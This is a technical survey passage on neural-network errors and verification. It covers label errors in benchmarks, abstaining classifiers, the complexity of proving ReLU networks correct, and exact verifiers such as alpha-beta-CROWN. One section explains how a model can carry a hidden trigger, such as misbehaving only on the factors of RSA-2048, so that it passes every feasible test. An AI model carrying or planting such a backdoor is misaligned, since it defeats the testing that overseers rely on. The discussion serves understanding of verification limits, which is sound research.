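Most work on adversarial examples tests for errors by invariance, which means that a permitted change to an input should not change the classifier's answer. This test can flag correct answers as well as miss errors. If the permitted change is too large, it can turn an image into a member of another class. Tramèr found an example among the 14 detectors. That detector's developers reported robustness on handwritten digits to changes of length 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With a change that large, an attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8, and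 the classifier would be right to change its answer.

Checking whether models agree requires no labels, but models can agree on a wrong answer. Garg's team tested an estimate that takes the rate of disagreement between two separately trained copies of a network as the error rate. It missed the true accuracy by 4.8 points on new CIFAR-10 photographs and by 24.4 points on digits from other collections, where the copies evidently shared many errors. Stronger and less similar models share errors too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that when two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, that answer was wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the paper's new human labels.

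### Errors in the labels themselves

Human labels usually decide whether an output is wrong, but many of the labels are wrong themselves. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program first flagged items whose label did not fit the predictions of a trained model. For most of the test sets, five online workers then looked at each flagged item, and the label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. The share of wrong labels was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The average across the ten sets was 3.3%. All these figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items that the program had not flagged. Even corrections that all five workers agreed on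 were sometimes wrong.

Checking every image gives a higher figure. Volkov's team trained seven annotators to go through all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers use as a test set. The annotators drew boxes around the objects that a person notices at first glance. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

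The annotators also could not settle the definitions in advance, and had to decide during the project how to treat a toy gun or a face seen in a mirror. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper turned out to be a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the deciding evidence came from outside the image.

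Careful people also disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new ImageNet labels with a set from 2020, for which people had also checked the whole validation set. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to the newer set and 15.7% according to the older one.

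Labelling mistakes matter most to someone who is looking for failures, because a classifier that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image appears to fail. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet images for which none of the 66 classifiers in one family predicted the original label. Among those with a clear answer in the newer labels, 61% had a wrong original label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that all 66 classifiers misclassified.

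CIFAR-10's labels are cleaner, but its classifiers are also more accurate. For 0.8% of its test images, the official label differs from the most common answer among about 50 people. The best classifier Guo tested on CIFAR-10 also disagrees with the official labels on 0.8% of images. Someone would therefore have to look at each of those images again to find out how many of the disagreements are the classifier's own errors.

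AI models can help with this second look, but not reliably. Guo asked two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On ImageNet images that many classifiers had failed, 86% of the labels that both models rejected were wrong, and these made up 68% of the wrong labels in that set. On ImageNet-A, a separate set of difficult photographs, the models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found. Volkov's team describes an earlier case study in which annotators reviewed difficult images where an older model, GPT-4o, disagreed with them. The annotators adopted the model's answer in about half the cases and kept their own in the rest. The team concludes that people and models do better together than either does alone.

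### Classifiers that may abstain

An engineer who cannot recognise every error can still have the classifier withhold doubtful answers. Researchers describe such a classifier by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers).

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to guarantee a chosen error rate for a trained network by having it answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. The method sorts a set of fresh labelled images by the network's confidence and tries a threshold. It calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of errors above that threshold, then raises or lowers the threshold until the limit is just below the target. The method allows a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails. With a target of 1%, a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy answered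 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, with a target of 2%, the network answered only about 26% of images.

Abstaining when a classifier is uncertain can still miss many of its errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small recent experiment with a CIFAR-10 network that made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The network's uncertainty was a fairly good sign of error: it was higher for a random error than for a random correct answer about 92% of the time. With a threshold chosen using 1,000 labelled images and a target of 5%, the system answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. Abstaining therefore stopped about 534 of the 708 errors and let about 174 through, while also withholding nearly 1,000 correct answers.

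Rabanser and Papernot trace this kind of shortfall to several causes, including ambiguous inputs, networks too limited for the task, too little data to set the threshold, and changes in the data after training. The cause most relevant to finding errors is poor ranking, in which the classifier gives some wrong answers higher confidence than some correct ones. Rescaling the confidences to match the observed accuracy, a common remedy for overconfidence, hardly helps with this because it leaves the order of the inputs almost unchanged.

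Gogulapati states that the guarantee limits an average error rate over inputs drawn from the same source as the labelled images, and that it does not apply to any individual image or to data that have changed.

Some theoretical results are stronger but need stronger assumptions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarises one that El-Yaniv and Wiener published in 2010. It assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule is on a finite list of candidates. If a learner answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree, it is never wrong, because the true rule is one of them. With enough data, the share of inputs it answers approaches 100%. For photographs, nobody has a list known to contain the true rule.

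Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow any test inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. Their algorithm receives the labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs together. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, it looks for classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the test inputs, and it abstains wherever they disagree. *Beyond Perturbations* proves that the algorithm makes few errors on the test inputs and rejects few inputs of the kind seen in training, though it may reject all others. The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of limited complexity, and the algorithm is efficient only if a program can quickly find the member of that class that best fits the data. Standard training of a deep network does not guarantee finding the best fit.

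*Certify or Refuse* (2026) does not count rejecting every input as a success. It assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same after training, and that no kind of input becomes more than a fixed number of times as common as before. The guarantee therefore does not cover an input that could never have come from the training source, although an attacker can send one.

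## How hard is it to prove that no failing input exists?

Some requirements are precise enough for a program to check, such as the rule for the small two-input network or the requirement that the class stay the same throughout a perturbation ball. Whether a failing input exists is then a purely mathematical question about the network's weights. For a ReLU network that runs once on each input, a complete verifier can always answer it eventually, but it may need far more time than anyone has.

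### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length n of the input. They call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 300, n³ is 27 million steps, which a laptop can do in a moment, while 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could do. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method.

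In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a problem that seems to have no fast method. Anyone given 300 names can check them by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

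The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that is quick to check, like the list of names. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast program can translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The P versus NP question is whether any of them has a fast method.

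Each problem in NP has a counting version, in which the task is to count the certificates. These counting problems make up the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), researchers widely believe that #P is harder than NP and even than some classes above NP.

Given a failing input, anyone can confirm that a neural network fails by running the network on it and comparing the output with the specification. A claim that no failing input exists has no obvious proof that is as easy to check. Most complexity theorists expect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof in any format, although nobody has proved this.

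The rules of a yearly contest between verifiers reflect the difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample that the organisers can run.

### Hiding a formula inside a network

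A standard NP-complete problem concerns logical formulas such as

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂).

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in it, such as "x₂" or "not x₁", is a literal. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here there are only four choices, and the only one that works is making both variables true. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ choices. SAT is NP-complete, even when every clause has exactly three literals (3-SAT).

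A ReLU network can encode the formula, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The network takes x₁ and x₂ as inputs, and the specification covers all values from 0 to 1.

1. Each clause gets a unit that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), where "not x" has the value 1 − x. For this formula, the units are ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a unit gives 0 when its clause is true and 1 when it is false.
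2. Each variable gets the term x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to one half and 1 − x above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.
3. The network's score is 1 minus all five of these terms.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Clause terms | Variable terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
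| (0.9, 0.8) | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 |

No term is negative on the unit square, so the score cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only where all five terms are zero. The variable terms are all zero only at the four corners, and the clause terms rule out every corner except (1, 1). Suppose the specification requires the score to stay below 1. The only failing input is then (1, 1), which is also the solution of the formula. If a formula had no solution, its network would have no failing input. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP.

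This also holds when the failing inputs fill a whole region instead of a single point. Suppose the specification instead requires a score of zero or less. The score is 2·min(x₁, x₂) − 1 inside the upper right quarter of the square, which is above zero, and it is zero or less everywhere else. Every input inside that quarter therefore fails, and rounding any of them to the nearest corner still gives the solution.

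Rounding works for longer formulas too. If the nearest corner makes some clause false, the term for that clause and the terms for its variables add up to at least 1, so the score cannot be positive. But with n variables and a single solution, the failing region fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the input box, so for n = 300 a random search would in practice never find it.

The unit square is also a perturbation ball, centred at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.5. If the sign of the score determines the class, checking whether the class stays the same throughout the ball also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Checking robustness around a single point can therefore be as hard as SAT.

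The example network needs seven hidden units. There is one for each of the three clauses and two for each of the two variables, one to compute ReLU(2x − 1) and one to pass x on. Ladner's team describes a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that uses this kind of encoding to turn random 3-SAT formulas with c clauses and v variables into networks with a single hidden layer of c + 2v units.

### The theorem and its repair

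In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof that checking whether a ReLU network meets a specification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the result but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

One half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. The original proof used a failing input as the certificate but didn't limit how many digits its numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on (passing their sum through) and which are off (giving zero). Once these are fixed, the network is a linear function, and the search for a failing input becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. A standard theorem about linear programs then guarantees that if a failing input exists, there is one with reasonably short numbers, which provides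 the limit missing from the original proof.

The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT, which requires the network's inputs to behave like true and false. The 2017 proof used a small group of units meant to let through only inputs within ε of 0 or 1, but it let through every input between 0 and 1. Katz's group later published a repair, and Sälzer and Lange gave a different one.

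Sälzer and Lange also looked for simpler networks that might be easy to verify, mostly without success. The problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their proof uses essentially the construction above, with the score shifted by a constant. The problem is also NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the two non-zero numbers, so using rounder or coarser weights does not make verification easy.

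The problem is easier when the network has few ReLU units. If the number of units is at most a fixed k, an algorithm can solve one linear program for each of the 2ᵏ on/off patterns. This takes polynomial time because 2ᵏ is a constant, but for k = 100 it requires about 10³⁰ linear programs.

### Searching region by region

Each on/off pattern that can occur corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear function. In the example, the units switch on or off along four lines: x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.5, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1. All four pass through the centre of the square and cut it into eight triangles. An algorithm can find the highest score by solving one linear program for each triangle and taking the best result, without trying inputs one by one.

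For larger networks, the number of regions becomes the problem. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a method that builds the regions layer by layer. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary. With d inputs, n such cuts make at most about nᵈ pieces. Within each piece, the next layer's units are again linear functions of the input, so they cut it into at most about nᵈ smaller pieces, and so on. A network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones, and the whole method takes about

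n^((ℓ−1)·d)

steps, times a factor that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, there are about a million regions, which are easy to search. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, there are about 10¹⁷. In an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can divide the input space into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ regions, one for each on/off pattern of the units. That is far fewer than the number of possible images but still far too many to search.

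Depth can create many regions even when a network has only one input variable. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight pieces, as does each further copy. Thirty copies use 60 units and produce more than a billion pieces. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even with one input variable, if the network can have any number of layers.

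They also asked whether a better method could keep the number of inputs out of the exponent on n. A method that took 2ᵈ · n³ steps, for example, would be practical for networks with many units and ten or twenty inputs. To show that such a method is unlikely to exist, they translated a version of the friends problem into networks with one hidden layer. In this version, the people are divided into k teams, and the task is to find a group of mutual friends with one member from each team.

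The network has one input per team, and each person gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. For example, if one team has the numbers 1 and 2 and the other has 4 and 8, the four possible pairs have the sums 5, 9, 6 and 10. The network adds one point for each input that equals the number of someone on its team, and one point for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum for a pair of friends. If the only friends are 2 and 4, the highest score is 3, at the input (2, 4). If there were no friends, it would be at most 2. In general, the network reaches its maximum of k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the teams contain the required group. Finding a group of k people therefore becomes a search over the values of only k inputs, and the best known methods for the friends problem also have running times with k in the exponent.

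Froese and colleagues proved that even estimating a network's highest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. The formula network makes this plausible, because its highest score is 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 0 if it has none, so even a very rough estimate would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not establish how slow the best method for a problem has to be, so Froese and colleagues relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that no method can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. A method that took 2^√n steps would contradict it. Assuming ETH, they proved that the number of inputs has to stay in the exponent of the running time, roughly as it does in the region-by-region search, so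 no method could do essentially better than that search.

The hypothesis turned out to be false. Cook (2026) reported on 27 October, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that satisfiability does not require exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI had announced a subexponential algorithm the day before. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. This algorithm can also count the solutions of a formula in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, and a computer has checked the proof.

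The lower bound that Froese and colleagues published in September has therefore lost its premise, and it is again unknown whether some method is much faster than searching region by region. Their proofs of NP-hardness don't use the hypothesis and remain valid. Their translation of the friends problem also remains valid, but it now supports a weaker conclusion. If a method kept the number of inputs out of the exponent of its running time, the friends problem could be solved without the group size in the exponent, which most specialists think is impossible.

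The new algorithms change nothing for anyone who wants to verify an actual network. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. For the faster of the paper's two versions, the formula must have 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a number with more than 39,000 digits), so no computer could store it.

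### Counting the violations

Deciding whether a network violates its specification is NP-complete. Counting the violations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any counting problem in #P. Marzari and colleagues proved this for inputs restricted to a grid, which has steps of 0.01 in their small example. Their proof encodes a formula as a network whose failing inputs correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions.

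The construction above has this property too. Without its last clause, the formula is (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), which has two solutions, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The corresponding network reaches a score of 1 at exactly these two points, so counting its failing inputs also counts the formula's solutions.

Counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is trivial. For example, if every clause in a formula has the form "x or y", with no "not", then making every variable true always solves it. Yet Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete. Similarly, an engineer may have one failing input and still have no feasible way to count the others.

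### Networks that run in a loop

A photo classifier runs once and gives its answer, but in other systems a network's output affects its next input. For instance, a controller that steers a vehicle changes the vehicle's position and then has to react to the new position. The specification may require that the system never enter a dangerous state, however long it runs.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network with at most four units per layer turns four numbers into four new ones and then takes those as its next input. They proved that such loops can carry out any computation. For every Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, they can construct a network that imitates it step by step.

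The network has to store a whole tape of zeros and ones in a single number. It writes the number in base 4, using the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. A tape that begins 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133… in base 4, and these three digits are worth 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. Numbers whose first digit is 1 are at most 1/2, and numbers whose first digit is 3 are at least 5/6. The network needs this gap to tell the two apart because a ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point.

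Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain the digit 0 or 2 and so do not represent any tape, but a specification normally covers a whole box of inputs, including these. Bournez and colleagues therefore use one of the four numbers as a flag. It becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays positive, so the specification can exclude such runs.

The difficulty of verifying these loops depends on how many repetitions the specification covers:

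- If the limit on repetitions is no larger than the length of the problem's description, verification is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary number such as 1,000,000,000, which takes ten digits to write but stands for a billion repetitions, verification is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no fast method, whatever the answer to P versus NP.
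- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. A program that could do so would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

Undecidability does not affect a classifier that runs once through a fixed number of layers. But Bournez and colleagues' construction also shows that verifying such a network is NP-complete even with only four inputs and no layer wider than four units. These hard networks are narrow and deep, while Sälzer and Lange's are wide with one hidden layer, so restricting only width or only depth does not make verification easy.

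### Failures locked behind a puzzle

The formula networks illustrate a more general problem, which is that a network can contain a test that is easy to run and very hard to pass. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Much of the world's encryption has relied on nobody being able to factor numbers of this size.

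A network can easily contain such a trigger. It only has to multiply two numbers from its input, compare the product with RSA-2048, and check that neither number is 1. ReLU units can do this because they can imitate logic circuits. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1. A multiplier like the one Dijkstra considered is made of many such operations.

An engineer who found the trigger in the weights would know that a failing input exists, since RSA-2048 is not prime, but would have to factor the number to produce that input. Random testing would not help, because if both factors have 1,024 binary digits, only two of the 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ possible pairs (the two primes in either order) set off the trigger. The model would pass every feasible test, but someone who later factored the number could make it fail.

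In this case, it is easy to decide whether a failing input exists but hard to find one. Anyone who understands the trigger could remove it without knowing the factors, but a trained network's weights do not come with an explanation of what they compute. Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant failures in it that nobody else can feasibly find.

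### What would a proof of P = NP change?

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote about it on Computational Complexity. He believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Such a proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every neural network, whatever its weights, and he sees no good way to do this.

Others are less sure that a proof of P ≠ NP is far away. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications. Researchers had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, who says nobody knows whether a proof of P ≠ NP will take a day or more than a year. Aaronson lowered his confidence in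 P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, then raised it to 96% after the new result.

If P = NP, and an algorithm for NP-complete problems were fast in practice, verifiers could quickly check any written specification of a network that runs once and find a counterexample whenever one existed. RSA-2048 could no longer keep a failure hidden, because factoring would be easy. (Factoring is probably not NP-complete, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.) The slow search in Tramèr's construction would also become fast, so any efficient detector of altered images would yield an efficient classifier that is robust at half the distance.

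Other obstacles would remain:

| Task | Obstacle | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a network violates a written rule | NP-complete | Fast |
| Counting the violations exactly | #P-complete | Not known to become fast, though good estimates would |
| Verifying a loop with no limit on repetitions | Undecidable | Still undecidable |
| Writing out every failing input | Length of the list | Unchanged |
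| Checking the labels of all photographs | No written rule for the correct class | Unchanged |

A proof that P = NP might also have no practical use. Fortnow points out that the method could be too slow to run, as happened with the new algorithms for 3-SAT.

A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that no method is fast on every network, but it would not show that any particular network is hard to verify. SAT solvers already handle many large formulas from industry, and Fortnow notes that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. The hardness proofs use networks with weights chosen to encode a puzzle, so they don't show whether networks trained on photographs are as hard to verify.

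## How far do exact verifiers get in practice?

For a small enough network, an engineer can write down the whole failing set. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the correct class is 1 when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. A network computes the score

s = ReLU(x₁ − 0.25) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) − 0.5

and answers 1 when s is positive. Each of its two ReLU units switches on when its input passes 0.25. This gives four on/off patterns, and the score is linear within each of them.

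| Units that are on | Score s | The network answers 1 when | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | Never | None |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 | None |
| Only the first | x₁ − 0.75 | x₁ > 0.75 | Triangle with corners (0.75, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.25) |
| Only the second | x₂ − 0.75 | x₂ > 0.75 | Triangle with corners (0, 0.75), (0, 1), (0.25, 0.75) |

When only the first unit is on, the network's output doesn't depend on x₂. At (0.9, 0.05), for example, the inputs add up to 0.95, so the correct class is 0, but the score is 0.15 and the network outputs 1. Each of the two triangles has an area of ½ × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/32, so the failing set covers exactly 1/16 of the square. The list is complete because the four regions cover the whole square and a line of algebra finds every failure in each region.

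This works because a written rule defines the correct class and there are only four patterns. Each further unit can double the number of patterns, so 10 units can have 1,024 and 300 units about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns never occur, but large networks still have too many to check one by one, so practical verifiers try to rule out many at once.

### Bounds, relaxation and branching

A team led from the University of Illinois develops the most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN). It won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2026. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the methods that α,β-CROWN combines, which the small network can illustrate.

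Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network makes no errors on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are each at most 0.7 and their sum is at most 0.95. The correct class there is always 0, so the verifier has to prove that s is never positive.

1. **Bound each unit.** The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network. Here x₁ − 0.25 lies between −0.25 and 0.45, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.45, and so does the second's. The score is therefore at most 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.4. This bound is too loose, because it allows both inputs to be 0.7 at once, although their sum cannot exceed 0.95.
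2. **Replace each ReLU with straight lines.** If a unit's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This step is called linear relaxation. In the example, the upper line for the first unit is (0.45/0.7)·x₁, or about 0.643x₁. The score is therefore at most 0.643(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5, which is at most 0.111. This is better than 0.4 because the formula keeps track of the sum of the inputs, but it is still positive.
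3. **Branch.** The verifier picks a unit and treats "off" and "on" as separate cases. If the first unit is off, it contributes nothing, and the score is at most 0.643 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.05, which settles that case. If it is on, it contributes exactly x₁ − 0.25, but the bound stays at 0.111, so the verifier also splits on the second unit. With that unit off, the score is x₁ − 0.75, and with it on, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both are at most −0.05, so the proof is complete.

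The proof needed three cases instead of four because one bound settled the first case without splitting on the second unit. In a large network, a single bound can settle a case that contains an enormous number of patterns. Combining splitting and bounding in this way is called branch and bound. If the bounds never become tight enough, the program keeps splitting until it has fixed every unit. The network is then linear, so the calculation is exact. The method is therefore complete, but in the worst case it must check exponentially many cases.

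The α and β in the verifier's name stand for two refinements. α is the slope of the lower line, which the verifier adjusts for every unit by gradient ascent. To prove that the small network classifies an input as 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.1, the verifier needs a lower bound on s. A slope of 0 gives only s ≥ −0.5, but a slope of 1 gives s ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.1, which proves the claim without branching.

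β is a set of multipliers, one for each branching decision such as "x₁ ≥ 0.25". They let the program use these decisions in its bounds without solving a separate linear program for each case. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of cases at once. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, the team added a method that discards parts of a case that the bounds have already settled, which can cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

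Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They divided the calculation between two graphics processors, which halved the peak memory per processor. But in deeper networks their program had to fall back on simple ranges for some units, which shifted the bounds by up to 792 on one network. Another way of dividing the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39%.

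### Mapping whole regions

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample. Other programs try to map all the inputs that lead to a given output, a set called the output's preimage. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) explains that for a piecewise linear network, the preimage is a union of flat-sided pieces, and there may be exponentially many of them. In the small network, the inputs that receive class 1 form three such pieces, and the two failing triangles are the parts of those pieces where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

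*PREMAP* (2024) presents a method that approximates this set with the same kind of bounds. For the small network, on the whole square, the relaxation gives

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ s ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5.

The network must therefore output 1 wherever the sum is above 1, and 0 wherever it is at most 2/3. The failing inputs cover 6.25% of the square, and all of them lie in the strip between those two lines, which covers 28%. Splitting on both units shrinks the strip to the two triangles. PREMAP similarly keeps splitting the part of the input space where its approximation is worst. It can stop at any time and still return a valid, if loose, approximation.

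Other programs divide the input space into boxes. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VeRAPAk, which splits boxes until it has classified each one as safe or unsafe, or until it runs out of time. It counts a box as unsafe if at least one point in it fails, so an unsafe box can also contain points that the classifier gets right.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses safe and unsafe regions to bound the probability of failure. For instance, if 90% of inputs fall in regions proved safe and 4% fall in regions proved to fail, the failure rate must lie between 4% and 10%. Such bounds can be useful even when the remaining regions are too intricate to map.

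Marzari and colleagues gave up certainty about each box for speed. Their program, ε-ProVe, repeatedly halves boxes, as their exact listing method does, but it tests random points in each box instead of calling a verifier. It records a box as safe if all the points are safe and as unsafe if all of them fail. Otherwise, it halves the box again, unless the box has reached a minimum size.

If less than a share R of a box were safe, the chance that n random points were all safe would be below Rⁿ. For R = 99.5% and n = 3,250, this is about 8 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that the guarantee of 99.5% safety fails for any of them is below 0.1%. But up to 0.5% of a box's volume may still consist of failing inputs, so the map can miss small failing regions.

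For two networks, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, an exact count took 234 and 196 minutes. ε-ProVe took less than half a second for each. It found safe areas of 78.5% and 43.7%, compared with exact figures of 79.1% and 44.5%.

### Why these maps suit networks with few inputs

Halving each input's range once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, or 32 for five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting on ReLU units avoids this growth, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

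The coverage guarantee for ε-ProVe weakens in the same way. Suppose the true safe area consists of boxes at least k grid steps wide in every direction. The program's boxes must line up with the grid, so a true box can lose up to one step at each end. So the program is guaranteed to find only a fraction ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe area, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 20, this is 81% for two inputs, 59% for five, and about 10⁻¹⁴¹ for 3,072.

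Aircraft collision avoidance suits these methods because engineers can write the requirements in terms of distances and speeds, so a program can test a network's outputs without human labels. The ACAS Xu system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and 300 units in six layers. Each network picks one of five turn advisories. Early verifiers took anywhere from seconds to days for a single check, and did not finish some of them. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

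Deciding whether a requirement holds is still much easier than mapping every violation. For one requirement on one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe needed 2,462 boxes to cover 97.5% of the input range, while the safe share estimated by random sampling was 99.3%.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) tested exact mapping on VCAS, a related family of small collision-avoidance networks, in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. On average, the exact method needed 131 pieces and 6,352 seconds to map the inputs that led to one advisory. PREMAP covered 91% of that set with 15 pieces in 12.8 seconds. The paper's own method, which uses random decision trees to propose boxes and tests each box with new samples, covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds, but about 0.06% of the volume it returned was wrong.

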